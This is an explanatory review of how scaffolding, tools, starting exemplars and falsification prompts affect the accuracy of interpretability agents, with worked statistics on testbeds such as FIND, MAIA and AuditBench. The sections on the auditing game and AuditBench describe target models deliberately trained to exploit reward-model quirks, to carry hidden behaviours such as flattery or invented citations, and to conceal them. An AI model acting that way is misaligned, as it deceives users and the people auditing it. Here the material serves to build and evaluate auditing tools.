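# What makes interpretability agents more accurate: scaffolding, tools and experiment budget

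## How agents are tested on targets with a known answer

Interpretability research tries to work out what a trained network computes and why it responds as it does. Much of this work is still manual. A researcher picks a neuron or a behaviour, feeds the network inputs, looks at the responses and writes down an explanation. An interpretability agent is a language model that does this job by choosing experiments, running them on a target and writing the explanation. The target may be a single function, one component of a network or a whole model. The agent's scaffold is the set of prompts, loops and helper programs around the language model that guide its next steps and carry out its experiments.

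As an invented example of the loop, suppose researchers build a target that takes a word and returns a number between 0 and 1, with high scores for stringed instruments. The agent knows only that it can send words. It starts with some common ones (apple, river, guitar, hammer), and only "guitar" scores high, at 0.96. It guesses that the target responds to music and tests this with "song", "concert", "drum", "trumpet" and "violin". "Violin" scores 0.97 and the others stay near zero, so the agent narrows its hypothesis to stringed instruments. It then tries "cello", "harp", "flute" and "shoelace". Only "cello" and "harp" score high, as the hypothesis predicts, and the agent reports it. If the agent had stopped after the first four words, it could have wrongly reported "music" or "guitars", because both fit the results up to that point.

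We can call them wrong only because the example came with its answer. For a neuron in an ordinary trained network, the correct answer isn't known, and a fluent but mistaken explanation can look just like a correct one. Researchers therefore build planted testbeds, which are sets of targets whose behaviour they put in themselves. They can then score each of the agent's reports, which makes ablations possible. In an ablation, they add, remove or vary one part of the agent's set-up, keep the rest the same, and compare the scores.

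Agents suit this kind of comparison better than people do. Anthropic pointed out in *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025) that once a person has investigated a planted target, they know the answer and cannot try again with a different tool. Human investigators also differ in skill, and experts are hard to recruit in large numbers. Researchers can run an agent a hundred times from the same initial state, fifty with the tool and fifty without.

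### Four testbeds

*FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) contains over 2,000 small functions. The agent can call a function on any input and see the output, but it cannot see the code. A thousand of the functions are numeric, such as linear functions, periodic functions and square roots. Another thousand operate on strings, for example by reversing a word or replacing a letter. The rest imitate parts of a neural network. Each of these uses a language model, Vicuna-13B, that is instructed either to score how closely a word relates to a chosen concept, such as road transport, or to apply a factual mapping, such as country to capital. The researchers complicated some functions by adding noise to the output, combining two functions into one, making a numeric function return junk values over an interval, or making the country-to-capital mapping return "undefined" for countries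 in Asia. To check whether Vicuna followed its instructions, they tested the concept functions on words that people had linked to each concept. Those words scored 0.85 on average, and unrelated words scored 0.08. The agents tested were GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama-2.

FIND's marking depends on the kind of function. For a numeric function *f* the agent must write code *g* that approximates it, and the code passes if the normalised squared error

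E[(*f*(*x*) − *g*(*x*))²] / E[*f*(*x*)²]

comes out below 0.1 for *x* between −128 and 128. For strings, the agent's code must reproduce the true output exactly on a set of ten test inputs. Explanations in words go through what Schwettmann and colleagues call a unit test. A second language model, a version of Vicuna fine-tuned for the purpose, reads the agent's description and three examples of input and output. One example comes from the real function and two come from other functions of the same type. The evaluator has to pick the real one, and it does this for ten such triplets per function. Guessing gets a third of them right, so the 0.33 that the Llama-2 agents scored on string functions is as good as nothing.

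These rules are not equally strict. On the same string functions, the GPT-4 agent scored 0.23 when the researchers ran its code and 0.82 when the evaluator read its descriptions. The numeric rule can also pass code that is wrong in an important way, as one of the published dialogues shows. The planted function stays at 9.7, drops steeply around *x* = 5.7 and then stays at 0.7. GPT-4 sampled every whole number from −50 to 50 and received outputs that showed the drop between 5 and 7, but it wrote code that puts the drop between −6 and 0. A calculation from the published function and code gives a normalised error of about 0.04 over the full range. The code passes because the two curves agree nearly everywhere, even though it misplaces the function's one interesting feature.

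*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) introduces a testbed of 130 object-recognition models, each with an injected reliance on an attribute that should not matter. For example, a bird detector gives higher scores when the background is a beach, and an apron detector does so when a woman wears the apron. There are 18 types of reliance, and some deliberately reverse the usual associations, as in an apron detector that gives higher scores when a man wears the apron. Li and colleagues injected each reliance without training, by connecting an existing object detector to a second network that checks for the attribute. The combined model returns the detector's full score if both the object and the attribute are present, a reduced score if only the object is present, and a low random score if the object is missing.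 A parameter sets the strength of the reliance. The agent runs on Claude Sonnet 3.5 and writes short Python scripts that generate images, edit them and read the target's scores.

Li and colleagues scored the agent's explanations in two ways. The predictiveness score is the share of twenty generated images for which the target responds as the explanation predicts. If the explanation is right, ten of the images should get a high response and ten a low one. This score doesn't require the planted answer, so it has the advantage of working just as well on a model about which nothing is known. But it measures whether an explanation predicts behaviour on those images, not whether it names the planted cause. The researchers also scored the true description this way to see how high a perfect explanation can score. In the second method, GPT-4 reads the true description and two candidate explanations,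 then chooses the candidate closer in meaning, ten times per pair. The result is only a comparison, so both candidates may still be inaccurate.

The third testbed is a single language model. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes how the original researchers trained it. Developers often train a language model against a reward model, a second network that learns to predict how people would rate an answer, and reward models have systematic quirks. The researchers trained the target to exploit such quirks and to conceal that it does so. Four teams of people first investigated the target without knowing the answer, in what the researchers called an auditing game. Anthropic then gave the same game to an investigator agent with tools for chatting with the target, searching its training data and examining its internal features.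 The agent wins a run if it uncovers the hidden goal, and the success rate is the share of runs it wins. Anthropic noted that it had also used this game while developing the agent, so the results may overstate the agent's ability.

Results from one target are weak evidence for general claims about tools. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), the largest of the language-model testbeds, has 56 targets. Each is a copy of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open model from Meta, trained to play a fictitious assistant with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, like constant flattery, show up in almost any conversation. Others need the right topic or user. For example, a model might favour Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions, invent citations when someone asks for sources on AI safety, or reserve uncritical praise for Anthropic's researchers. Each behaviour has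 four versions, which differ in how the researchers trained the behaviour into the model and how they trained the model not to confess.

The agent in AuditBench is Claude Haiku 4.5. By default it can chat with the target and set its system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a conversation). Sheshadri and colleagues then add one tool at a time, for 13 configurations in all. The agent keeps a research log and a running list of candidate behaviours. The scaffold keeps prompting it to continue until it has generated 25,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), not counting text returned by tools. At the end the agent must cut its findings down to ten predictions, and another language model, used as a classifier, decides whether any of them captures the planted behaviour. The researchers ran this 16 times for each target with each tool configuration.

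The rule is generous because an agent can make ten predictions with no penalty for nine wrong ones. A success therefore shows that the behaviour was somewhere on the agent's list, not that the agent had settled on it. An agent that listed ten common suspicions about language models without running any experiments would presumably be right sometimes, since flattery, for example, is an obvious guess. The rule can also be harsh. The base model has quirks that the researchers did not remove, and an agent that correctly reports one of them gets no credit.

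Planting a behaviour can also introduce others that nobody intended. After their first round of experiments, Sheshadri and colleagues searched the transcripts for behaviour they had not planted. In 20.3% of the transcripts they sampled, the target ran on past the end of its reply and made up the user's next message. They traced this to a bug in one of the two methods for training models not to confess: on average, 11.2% of the examples in that data had a user's message where the assistant's reply should have been. They corrected the data, retrained the affected models and reran all the experiments. This is reassuring about the current numbers, but the episode also suggests that a target with a "known answer" may have other behaviours that nobody has found. Sheshadri and colleagues say that their checks cannot rule out subtler side effects. A smaller problem is that they tuned their tools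 on 12 of the 56 targets used in the tests.

### Reading an ablation and its error

With chat alone, the AuditBench agent succeeds in 35.5% of runs. Suppose it succeeds in 34.5% of runs when given an extra tool. Each percentage rests on 896 runs, 16 on each of 56 targets. If the runs were independent with success probability *p*, the standard error of the rate would be √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With *p* = 0.355 and *n* = 896, this is 0.016, or 1.6 percentage points. The difference between two such rates has a standard error of about 2.3 points, so a ten-point drop would be clear evidence that the tool did harm, but a one-point drop could easily be chance. Sheshadri and colleagues gave a rate of "about 37%" for the default agent in their March 2026 summary. Its gap from 35.5% is also too small to distinguish from chance, and the retraining may or may not explain it.

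The error grows quickly as the comparison gets narrower. A single cell of the results, one tool on one target, holds 16 runs, so at a true rate of 50% the standard error is √(0.25/16), or 12.5 points. Eight successes in 16 are compatible with a true rate between about a quarter and three quarters, and even zero successes are compatible with a rate of up to about 17%. Twelve tools on 56 targets also make 672 comparisons with the default agent, and a test with a one-in-twenty false alarm rate would flag about thirty of them even if none of the tools had any effect. A jump from 1 success in 16 to 15 in 16 is far too large to be luck, but a jump from 5 to 8 is very weak evidence, particularly if someone picked it out of the table afterwards because it looked interesting.

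The 896 runs are not 896 separate pieces of evidence, although everything above treats them that way. Sheshadri and colleagues report that the default agent identified a concern for animal welfare that leads the model to withhold information in 60 of 64 runs, but a habit of deferring to users who are wrong in only 17 of 64. On one of the models with a bias against AI regulation, it succeeded in 1 run of 16. If every run had the same 35.5% chance of success, 64 runs would give about 23 successes, with a standard deviation of about 4, so 60 would be practically impossible. The outcome depends heavily on the target, so after a few runs on a target we learn little more from the rest.

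The standard error of 1.6 points is a fair estimate, or even a slightly too large one, of how much the agent's score would vary if it were rerun on the same 56 models, because targets that it always or never solves add almost no randomness. Most readers, though, want to know whether a tool would help on hidden behaviours outside the testbed, and for that question the targets are themselves a sample. If all 16 runs on a target always gave the same result, there would in effect be 56 observations, and the standard error would be √(0.355 × 0.645/56), or 6.4 points. If the four versions of a behaviour also always gave the same result, there would be 14 observations and an error of nearly 13 points. The true figure lies somewhere between 1.6 points and these extremes. Running each target 160 times would reduce the smaller error but hardly change the larger one, which only more targets, and more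 varied ones, can reduce.

An ablation tests both versions of the agent on the same targets, so differences in how hard the targets are largely cancel out. But how much the tool helps can still vary widely from one target to the next. One tool in AuditBench raised the count for the deferring behaviour from 17 to 41 of 64 and lowered the count for animal welfare from 60 to 37. The totals for the two behaviours are 77 of 128 without the tool and 78 with it, so an average would show almost no effect. A different mix of behaviours in the testbed could have made the same tool look very good or very bad.

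The testbeds differ widely in how many targets they include. FIND has many. GPT-4 succeeded on 33% of a thousand numeric functions, a rate with a standard error of 1.5 points. Each observation comes from a different function, but the functions are built from a limited stock of templates and are less varied than their number suggests. For the 130 vision models, each predictiveness score is based on 20 images, so one image is worth five points and a score of 75% has a standard error of almost ten points. Averaging over all the models reduces the error to less than one point. Anthropic's auditing game has only one target. Many runs can establish quite precisely how often an agent succeeds on it, but they provide almost no evidence of how the agent would do on another target.

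When AuditBench compares tools, it gives each agent the same budget of generated tokens. A tool that returns a hundred of the target's responses in one call uses no more of that budget than a tool that returns one, so two agents with equal budgets can see very different amounts of evidence. Fixing the token budget is sensible if the agent's own reasoning is the scarce resource. A researcher who pays for every query to the target might prefer to fix the number of queries, and could well get a different ranking of the tools.

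## Starting examples and tools for making inputs

An agent can only explain a response it has managed to provoke. This is harder when the target responds to a narrow concept than a broad one, because agents tend to start with everyday words. Schwettmann and colleagues noticed this habit in tests on FIND's concept functions, which score how closely a word relates to a hidden concept. The agents often began with words like "apple", "dog" and "car", even though the prompt encouraged them to try common and obscure words from many categories. Those everyday words reveal nothing about a function that responds to arachnids or to *The New York Times*.

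One published dialogue shows how much luck affects whether the first inputs are useful. GPT-4's target concept was road transport, and the first words it tried were cat, dog, fish, tree, car and house. "Car" scored 0.98 and the others scored below 0.002, so GPT-4 had a lead after a single call. If the concept had been arachnids, the same words would probably have given it no lead.

Loosely related words don't help much either. In the same dialogue, "airplane" scored 0.0014 and "dog" scored 0.0013, although an airplane is much closer to the concept. Only very closely related words, such as "bicycle" (0.41) and "scooter" (0.54), got intermediate scores. An agent that hasn't found the concept therefore gets almost no hint where to look next. If one word in 200 triggers the target and the agent picks words at random, the chance of at least one hit in *n* words is 1 − (1 − 1/200)ⁿ, which is about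 10% for 20 words and 39% for 100. An agent that sticks to everyday words will do worse if the triggering words are unusual. The FIND agents also gave up early. GPT-4 called the function about four times per target on average and GPT-3.5 about twice, although each call could contain many words.

### Exemplars with and without experiments

The obvious remedy is to give the agent exemplars, which are inputs paired with the target's responses, before it starts. Schwettmann and colleagues compared three conditions. In the first, the agent had no exemplars and chose every input itself. In the second, the language model wrote its description using only the target's responses to ten fixed inputs. In the third, the agent started with the same ten exemplars and could then run its own experiments. They tested each condition on FIND's 200 concept functions ("entities") and 75 factual mappings ("relations"),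 and graded the descriptions with the triplet test, in which guessing scores about 0.33.

| Model | Entities: agent alone | Entities: exemplars alone | Entities: exemplars, then experiments | Relations: agent alone | Relations: exemplars alone | Relations: exemplars, then experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.56 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.39 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
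| Llama-2 70B | 0.34 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.42 |

On entities, exemplars raised GPT-4's score by 0.33 and experiments then added nothing, perhaps because the exemplars already reveal the concept. When "tarantula" and "scorpion" score high and eight unrelated words score low, there is little left to find out. Experiments may also have improved GPT-4's descriptions in ways the test is too coarse to detect. The evaluator only has to tell a matching word from two words that belong to other concepts, so "animals" and "spiders and their relatives" could often earn the same score on an arachnid function. The score could still have risen above 0.89, though, because the evaluator picks the right word 98% of the time when given the true description.

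On relations, adding experiments to the exemplars raised GPT-4's score by 0.18, probably because two examples of a mapping often fit more than one rule. In a made-up case, the exemplars show that Germany returns "German" and Italy returns "Italian". The function could be returning the country's language or the adjective for its people. An agent that can run experiments can try Brazil, get "Portuguese", and rule out the adjective.

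GPT-4 also did well on relations when given no exemplars. A useful first input is easier to guess for relations, since the prompt suggested places, events and people, and 8 of the 25 underlying relations take a country as input. Once the agent tries the right kind of input, it can learn a lot from the output, whereas a concept function returns only a number.

On entities, GPT-3.5 trailed GPT-4 by 0.17 when both started without exemplars, but by only 0.01 when both had exemplars and could experiment. So most of GPT-4's advantage on these functions came from finding words that triggered the target, and GPT-3.5 could recognise the concept nearly as well once it had those words. On relations, the gap shrank only from 0.41 to 0.24. GPT-3.5 was 0.10 behind with exemplars alone, but experiments then added 0.18 to GPT-4's score and only 0.04 to GPT-3.5's. GPT-3.5 apparently either couldn't design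 follow-up tests that settled the remaining ambiguity or couldn't use the results.

The Llama-2 scores warrant more caution because these models often made up the function's outputs instead of calling it, so their "agent alone" runs frequently involved no experiment. They still scored 0.46 and 0.47 on relations, above GPT-3.5's 0.37, so a relations score a little above a third is poor evidence that an agent learned anything from the target.

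If we assume, pessimistically, that the ten triplets for a function always succeed or fail together, GPT-4's gain of 0.33 on entities has a standard error of about 0.04, and its gain of 0.18 on relations has one of about 0.06. The 75 relation functions are variants of only 25 relations, and if scores on the variants also rise and fall together, the standard error for relations grows to about 0.10. The gain on relations is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The difference between 0.78 and 0.74 could easily be chance.

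A bigger limitation is that two of the ten exemplars came from a list of related words or inputs that people had drawn up for that very function, while the other eight were distractors. Nobody can write such a list for a component they don't yet understand, so the comparison shows how well an agent does after someone who knows the answer has found relevant inputs for it. Schwettmann and colleagues also ran the comparison only on the types of function where the agents' simple first guesses had held them back, so it doesn't show whether exemplars would help as much on FIND's numeric and string functions.

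Fifty of the 75 relation functions have a narrow region where the normal rule fails. The agents also missed this exception in almost every case, which Schwettmann and colleagues attribute to limited sampling. A pair of related exemplars can easily fall outside the region too, and an agent that already has a working rule has less reason to keep looking. Missing the exception barely affects the scores in the table, because only two of the ten test examples for such a function come from that region.

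### How MAIA combines photographs, generated images and edits

Researchers can compute exemplars for a component of a trained network without knowing what the component does. They run a large dataset through the network and keep the inputs that produce the component's strongest responses. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) introduces MAIA, an agent that investigates vision networks and can compute exemplars this way. MAIA runs on GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can also read images, and writes short Python programs that call its tools. It usually studies a single neuron, and each experiment returns the neuron's activation, which is the number the neuron outputs for an image.

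MAIA's exemplar tool returns the 15 images that most activate the neuron, drawn from the validation set of ImageNet, a large photograph collection. It darkens everything in each image except the region responsible for the activation. A second tool generates new images from text with the image model Stable Diffusion. A third generates an image and changes one thing in it with an editing model, InstructPix2Pix, so that MAIA can compare the activation before and after. MAIA chooses which tools to use and in what order, and it often starts with the exemplars.

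MIT CSAIL's *MIT researchers advance automated interpretability in AI models* describes how MAIA used exemplars and synthetic images together to study one neuron. The exemplars showed people in formal clothes, with close-ups of their chins and necks, and MAIA considered facial expressions, chins and neckties as explanations. These tend to occur together in photographs, so more photographs of the same kind would not have separated them. MAIA then tested the explanations with synthetic images, and adding a bow tie to a picture of a face raised the neuron's activation. The result favours the tie because the face and chin were already in the picture. Generated images can also show combinations that a dataset is unlikely to contain, such as a horse with antelope horns.

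These experiments depend on the image tools doing what the agent asks. Rott Shaham and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion sometimes drew a flag when MAIA asked for a flagpole without one, and that the editing model sometimes removed the wrong object or changed too much of the picture. If MAIA doesn't notice, it draws conclusions from images that don't test what it intended. The researchers told MAIA to phrase edits as replacements ("replace the bowtie with a plain shirt") because the tools handle removals badly, but some failures remained.

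Generated images can mislead the agent even when the tools work. MAIA sometimes produced one image with a higher activation than any exemplar, stopped experimenting and reported a description that fitted only that image, as it did in one run with an underwater scene. The prompt may have contributed, since it included an instruction to update hypotheses only when activations were higher than in earlier experiments. A low activation can be just as informative, particularly when the hypothesis predicts a high one.

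### The tool ablation

Rott Shaham and colleagues ran their tool ablation on 25 real neurons from each of three trained networks, so they had no planted answers to compare against. The networks were ResNet-152, an image classifier; DINO, which learned from images without labels; and the image half of CLIP, which learned to match images with text.

Each description's score measured how well it predicted the neuron's behaviour. One copy of GPT-4 turned candidate descriptions into prompts for new images. Another copy picked the seven prompts that best fitted a given description and the seven that fitted it least. DALL-E 3 then generated the images. If the description is good, images from the best-fitting prompts should activate the neuron strongly and the others should not.

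The researchers tested MAIA with exemplars but no image generation, with generated images but no exemplars, and with DALL-E 3 in place of Stable Diffusion. They report that the first two versions did worse than the full agent on average but still worked to some extent. The table gives the published mean activations for images that should and should not activate the neuron, with the gap between them in brackets.

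| Network | Exemplars only | Stable Diffusion | DALL-E 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 3.53 and 1.54 (1.99) | 3.56 and 1.33 (2.23) | 4.64 and 1.53 (3.11) |
| DINO | 1.48 and −0.37 (1.85) | 1.98 and −0.23 (2.21) | 1.88 and −0.27 (2.15) |
| CLIP | 2.34 and 1.90 (0.44) | 3.62 and 1.75 (1.87) | 4.34 and 1.90 (2.44) |

No column is labelled as the full agent, so these numbers are hard to interpret. The description of the ablation suggests that the Stable Diffusion column is the version without exemplars. But its scores for non-matching images on ResNet-152 and CLIP, 1.33 and 1.75, are identical to the full agent's scores in the main experiment with 100 neurons per network. This could be a coincidence, or the column could be the full agent. If the column is the version without exemplars, generated images alone did better than exemplars alone on all three networks. If it is the full agent,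 the improvement came from adding generated images to exemplars, and the table doesn't show how MAIA does without exemplars.

Either way, MAIA did worst when it could only look at photographs, by a large margin for CLIP and a modest one for the other two networks. The test used only synthetic images, which may explain some of the difference. A description based on photographs has to carry over to a different kind of picture, while an agent that experimented with synthetic images has already seen how the neuron responds to them.

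The same problem affects the comparison of image generators. DALL-E 3 widened the gap considerably on ResNet-152 and somewhat on CLIP, but not on DINO. With 25 neurons per network, the small difference on DINO could be chance. Rott Shaham and colleagues take the improvement as a sign that MAIA is limited more by the quality of its tools than by its ability to use them. This is plausible because Stable Diffusion often ignored instructions, but DALL-E 3 also generated the test images, so the agent that used it experimented with images from the same source as the test.

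Some methods that run no experiments also come close to MAIA. Rott Shaham and colleagues compared it with CLIP-Dissect, an older method that labels a neuron from its responses to a fixed set of images. Across 100 neurons per network, CLIP-Dissect's activation gap between matching and non-matching images was 2.23 on ResNet-152 and 1.81 on CLIP, slightly larger than MAIA's 2.17 and 1.66. MAIA was clearly ahead on DINO, where its matching images reached a mean activation of 1.93 against 0.44. So a set of images and a good labelling method can work well when the task is only to name what activates a neuron.

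The researchers also built 85 planted neurons from an object detector that responds to a chosen concept. Some respond to one concept, some to either of two, and some to a concept only when another is present, such as a dog with a leash. Human judges saw the true label and chose the closer of two descriptions. They preferred MAIA's description to one from MILAN, a captioning model that works only from exemplars, in 73% of trials, and to a human expert's in 53%. The test covered only the complete agent, so it doesn't show which of MAIA's tools were responsible for the result.

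### When photographs cannot separate two causes

Experiments gave MAIA a clearer advantage on a task with misleading exemplars. Rott Shaham and colleagues trained a small image classifier on four dog breeds, each tied to a particular background. They changed the pairings in the test images, so a classifier that relied on backgrounds would do badly. They selected 50 informative neurons and asked MAIA which ones responded to a breed regardless of background, and MAIA kept 22. A new classifier built on those 22 neurons reached 83.7% accuracy, compared with 77.9% for one built on all 50 and 73.1% for the original network.

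For comparison, GPT-4V captioned the same neurons from their exemplars alone, and the researchers kept the 23 whose captions mentioned dogs. A classifier built on those 23 reached only 69.0%, about the same as one built on 22 random neurons (70.5%). If all of a neuron's exemplars show a dog in snow, a caption about the dog seems natural even when the snow causes the response. MAIA often tested for this by generating images of all four breeds in different settings and comparing the activations.

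The 14.7-point difference may partly reflect the different tasks the models were given, as well as what experiments add. The researchers told MAIA what a misleading neuron was and asked it to identify them, but they only asked GPT-4V to write captions, which they then sorted. If someone had asked GPT-4V directly whether the background might explain the exemplars, it could have rejected some of the bad neurons without running any experiments. It still couldn't have tested whether the background was responsible, because photographs in which dog and snow always appear together fit both explanations equally well.

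### Later agents

These comparisons date from 2023 and 2024 and used language models far behind current ones. Nobody appears to have repeated either comparison with a model from 2025 or 2026. Later researchers have mostly kept the combination of starting examples and tools for making inputs, and varied other things. Li and colleagues based their agent's tools on MAIA's, including exemplars, generation and editing. They replaced GPT-4V with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and also let the agent write code more freely and reuse variables from earlier experiments. Because so much changed at once, comparing the two agents' accuracy would reveal little about the effect of any single change.

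*AnyBottle* (2026) uses a MAIA-style agent to label visual concepts. It puts the exemplars into the agent's instructions before the first experiment of every run, and also gives the agent a tool for fetching exemplars itself. The agent can then generate and edit images for up to 25 rounds.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) has the closest recent design, which it applies to components of a language model. In one arm, a research agent investigates each component. In the other, Claude Opus 4.1 reads a fixed batch of experimental results and describes the component in a single pass. The batch covers ten of the twenty example prompts given to the agent, and includes experiments on the model's internals as well as plain responses. Because both arms start from examples, the design can measure what an agent gains by choosing its own experiments, but not what it gains from the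 examples.

A current model would probably do better than GPT-4 did on FIND's narrow concepts. It could send several hundred varied words in one call, which alone might close much of the gap between 0.56 and 0.89. Searching is harder when the target is a whole language model, because there are vastly more possible conversations than words. One AuditBench model, for example, invents citations only when someone asks for sources on AI safety. Exemplars are also harder to compute. Researchers can rank every image in a dataset by how strongly it activates a neuron, but they have no ready-made score for how suspicious a reply is, so they first have to decide what counts as odd.

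## Instructions to run tests that could disprove the hypothesis

Once an agent has found an input that triggers the target, it usually forms a hypothesis about why. Its next experiments should show whether the hypothesis is right, but many can't, because rival hypotheses predict the same results.

### Informative and uninformative tests

GPT-4's run on FIND's road-transport function contains both kinds of test. Its first call showed that the function responds to "car", a result that fits many explanations. The table shows what three of those explanations predict for five words GPT-4 tried later, next to the scores that Schwettmann and colleagues published.

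| Word | "Vehicles" | "Ground vehicles" | "Road vehicles" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bus | high | high | high | 0.9763 |
| television | low | low | low | 0.0002 |
| boat | high | low | low | 0.0004 |
| helicopter | high | low | low | 0.0011 |
| train | high | high | low | 0.1294 |

All three explanations predict a high score for "bus" and a low one for "television", so neither word helps to choose between them. "Boat" and "helicopter" do help, because a function that responds to vehicles in general should give them high scores.

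Bayes' rule puts a number on the difference. The odds between two hypotheses after a result are the odds before it multiplied by

P(result | first hypothesis) / P(result | second hypothesis).

Suppose the function gives a word the score its concept requires nine times out of ten. A low score for "boat" then has probability 0.9 under "road vehicles" and 0.1 under "vehicles", so it multiplies the odds in favour of "road vehicles" by nine. A high score for "bus" has probability 0.9 under both, so it doesn't change the odds, and testing fifty more words like "bus" wouldn't either.

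GPT-4 rightly dropped "vehicles" after the low scores for boats and aircraft. But it then reported that the function selects for "ground transportation vehicles", although "train" had scored only 0.13. That score isn't conclusive, since "bicycle" and "scooter" also scored in the middle, but GPT-4 should have followed up with "tram" or "subway" and didn't. It also didn't test words like "motorway" or "traffic", which could have shown whether the function responds only to vehicles or to road transport more broadly.

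An agent trying to disprove its hypothesis needs to test both inputs that fit it and inputs that don't, because it doesn't know whether the hypothesis is too broad or too narrow. Inputs that fit can expose a hypothesis that is too broad, a point that *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) credits to the psychologists Klayman and Ha. For example, "boat" fits "vehicles", and its low score disproved that hypothesis. Exposing a hypothesis that is too narrow takes inputs that don't fit. If GPT-4 had guessed "cars", then "taxi" and "limousine" would presumably have scored high and the guess would have survived, while "bus" would have refuted it.

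### Asking for disproof in the prompt

FIND's prompt for these functions contains no instruction to run tests that could disprove the current hypothesis. Nobody appears to have published an ablation that adds such an instruction to an interpretability agent's prompt and changes nothing else. The closest controlled comparisons come from puzzles with a hidden rule and from document search.

In a classic 1960 experiment, the psychologist Peter Wason told 29 people that 2-4-6 fitted a rule and asked them to find the rule by proposing other triples. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Someone who guesses "even numbers going up by two" and tests only triples that fit the guess, such as 8-10-12, will hear "yes" every time and never discover that the guess is wrong. As Jhaveri and colleagues recount, the six people who got the rule right on their first announcement had run 1.79 tests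 that contradicted their current guess for every test that fitted it. Among people whose first announcement was wrong, the ratio was 0.24.

Jhaveri and colleagues gave a version of the puzzle to eight language models. They tested three of the models with and without a mode that writes out reasoning before answering, which made 11 configurations. Each game starts with a triple that satisfies four rules, including the hidden one. For example, 97, 67 and 37 are all prime, are all positive and never increase. The model then alternates between stating a guess and testing a new triple for 45 rounds, and learns only whether each triple fits the hidden rule. It succeeds if any of its guesses matches that rule. Each configuration played 80 games with each prompt.

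The researchers compared the ordinary prompt with two others. Think-in-Opposites instructs the model to pick a feature of the example, think of a triple with the opposite feature, and test whether it still fits the rule. It also instructs the model to test triples that contradict its current idea as well as ones that confirm it. Dual-Goal instructs the model to find two rules, one for the triples that fit (labelled DAX) and one for those that don't (MED). The table gives average success rates, calculated from the results for each model.

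| Configurations | Ordinary prompt | Think-in-Opposites | Dual-Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six with written reasoning | 42% | 55% | 57% |
| Five without | 19% | 25% | 13% |

Jhaveri and colleagues summarise the gain as a rise from 42% to 56%, but those figures match only the configurations with written reasoning. Without written reasoning, Think-in-Opposites helped a little and Dual-Goal made results worse. The success rate of Qwen3-32B without reasoning fell from 33% to 10% under Dual-Goal, and all its remaining successes came on the first guess, before it had tested anything.

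With reasoning, the same model ran 0.54 contradicting tests per fitting test under Think-in-Opposites, up from 0.14, and its success rate rose from 41% to 61%. Better tests probably explain some of this gain, but the new prompt also made the model write about 40% more per turn, so longer reasoning may have contributed. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest model in the study, improved only from 73% to 78%, which could easily be chance with 80 games. It already ran 0.66 contradicting tests per fitting test under the ordinary prompt, so it had less to gain from the instruction.

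Jhaveri and colleagues also tried Think-in-Opposites on the Blicket test, which is closer to an interpretability agent's work. The model places objects on a machine, sees whether the machine turns on, and has to work out which objects matter and how they combine. MAIA faced a similar problem with planted neurons that responded to a dog only when a leash was present. With Think-in-Opposites, average success on the Blicket test, over 192 games per configuration, rose from 52% to 62% for the five configurations with reasoning and stayed at about 44% for the four without.

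The evidence on newer models comes from *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (Xiao and Yu, 2026). Agents answered questions by searching a small collection of documents about fictional people and events. The user suggested a wrong answer and asked the agent to check it. Xiao and Yu added one sentence to the system prompt, telling the agent to search for evidence against its leading hypothesis before answering. Accuracy rose by 30.1 points for GLM-5 and 23.0 points for Qwen3-Next. It hardly changed for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which the wrong suggestion hadn't misled in the first place, and it fell by 10.5 points for MiniMax M2.5.

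MiniMax got worse even though it opened opposing documents in 7 percentage points more of the trials. The problem seems to have been how it used them. Without the added sentence, it gave the wrong answer in 45% of the trials in which it had opened an opposing document, though this measure can also count answers that only mention the wrong name. With "train", GPT-4 similarly kept its description despite having a result that counted against it. GLM-5 shows the reverse pattern. It opened opposing documents only 1.5 points more often, so the sentence may mainly have changed how it weighed what it read. Xiao and Yu call these comparisons exploratory.

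An interpretability agent faces a harder problem than either task poses, because its target may give noisy, graded responses and its inputs can be any word, image or conversation. An instruction to seek disproof also can't help an agent that hasn't yet triggered the target. Once the agent has done so, the instruction seems worth adding for a model that reasons before it answers, but the effect will depend on the model. GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol also improved in Xiao and Yu's experiment, so not all newer models test their guesses unprompted. MiniMax's result is a good reason to measure the instruction's effect on planted targets before relying on it.

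### Building the tests into the loop

A scaffold can run tests that could disprove a hypothesis whether or not the language model would have chosen them. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes one such scaffold, called FeatureExplainer. It mostly targets features from sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which are networks trained to split a model's activations into many features, with only a few active at once. The features come from Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google.

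FeatureExplainer starts with one or more hypotheses, which it can write from the texts that most activate the feature. For each hypothesis, it writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 matched negative controls, which resemble those prompts but shouldn't activate the feature. It runs all 24 through the target model and records the activations.

FeatureExplainer then scores each hypothesis on seven metrics. Two of them, a *t*-test and an effect size, compare activations on the two sets of prompts. In the other five, a language model or a text-similarity model rates how well the hypothesis fits examples that do and don't activate the feature. In one of these, a language model tries to pick out the activating examples using only the hypothesis. FeatureExplainer ranks the hypotheses on each metric and averages the ranks.

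The agent uses the weakest metrics to decide what to revise. If the language model can't pick out the activating examples, the hypothesis is probably too broad. If activations barely differ between the two sets, the hypothesis doesn't predict them reliably. The agent writes new hypotheses that address the weakness and differ from earlier ones, then repeats the loop. It stops when its budget runs out, or when the leading hypothesis is stable and new controls produce no further counterexamples. If two hypotheses with different meanings do about equally well, FeatureExplainer reports both and notes that the feature may respond to several things.

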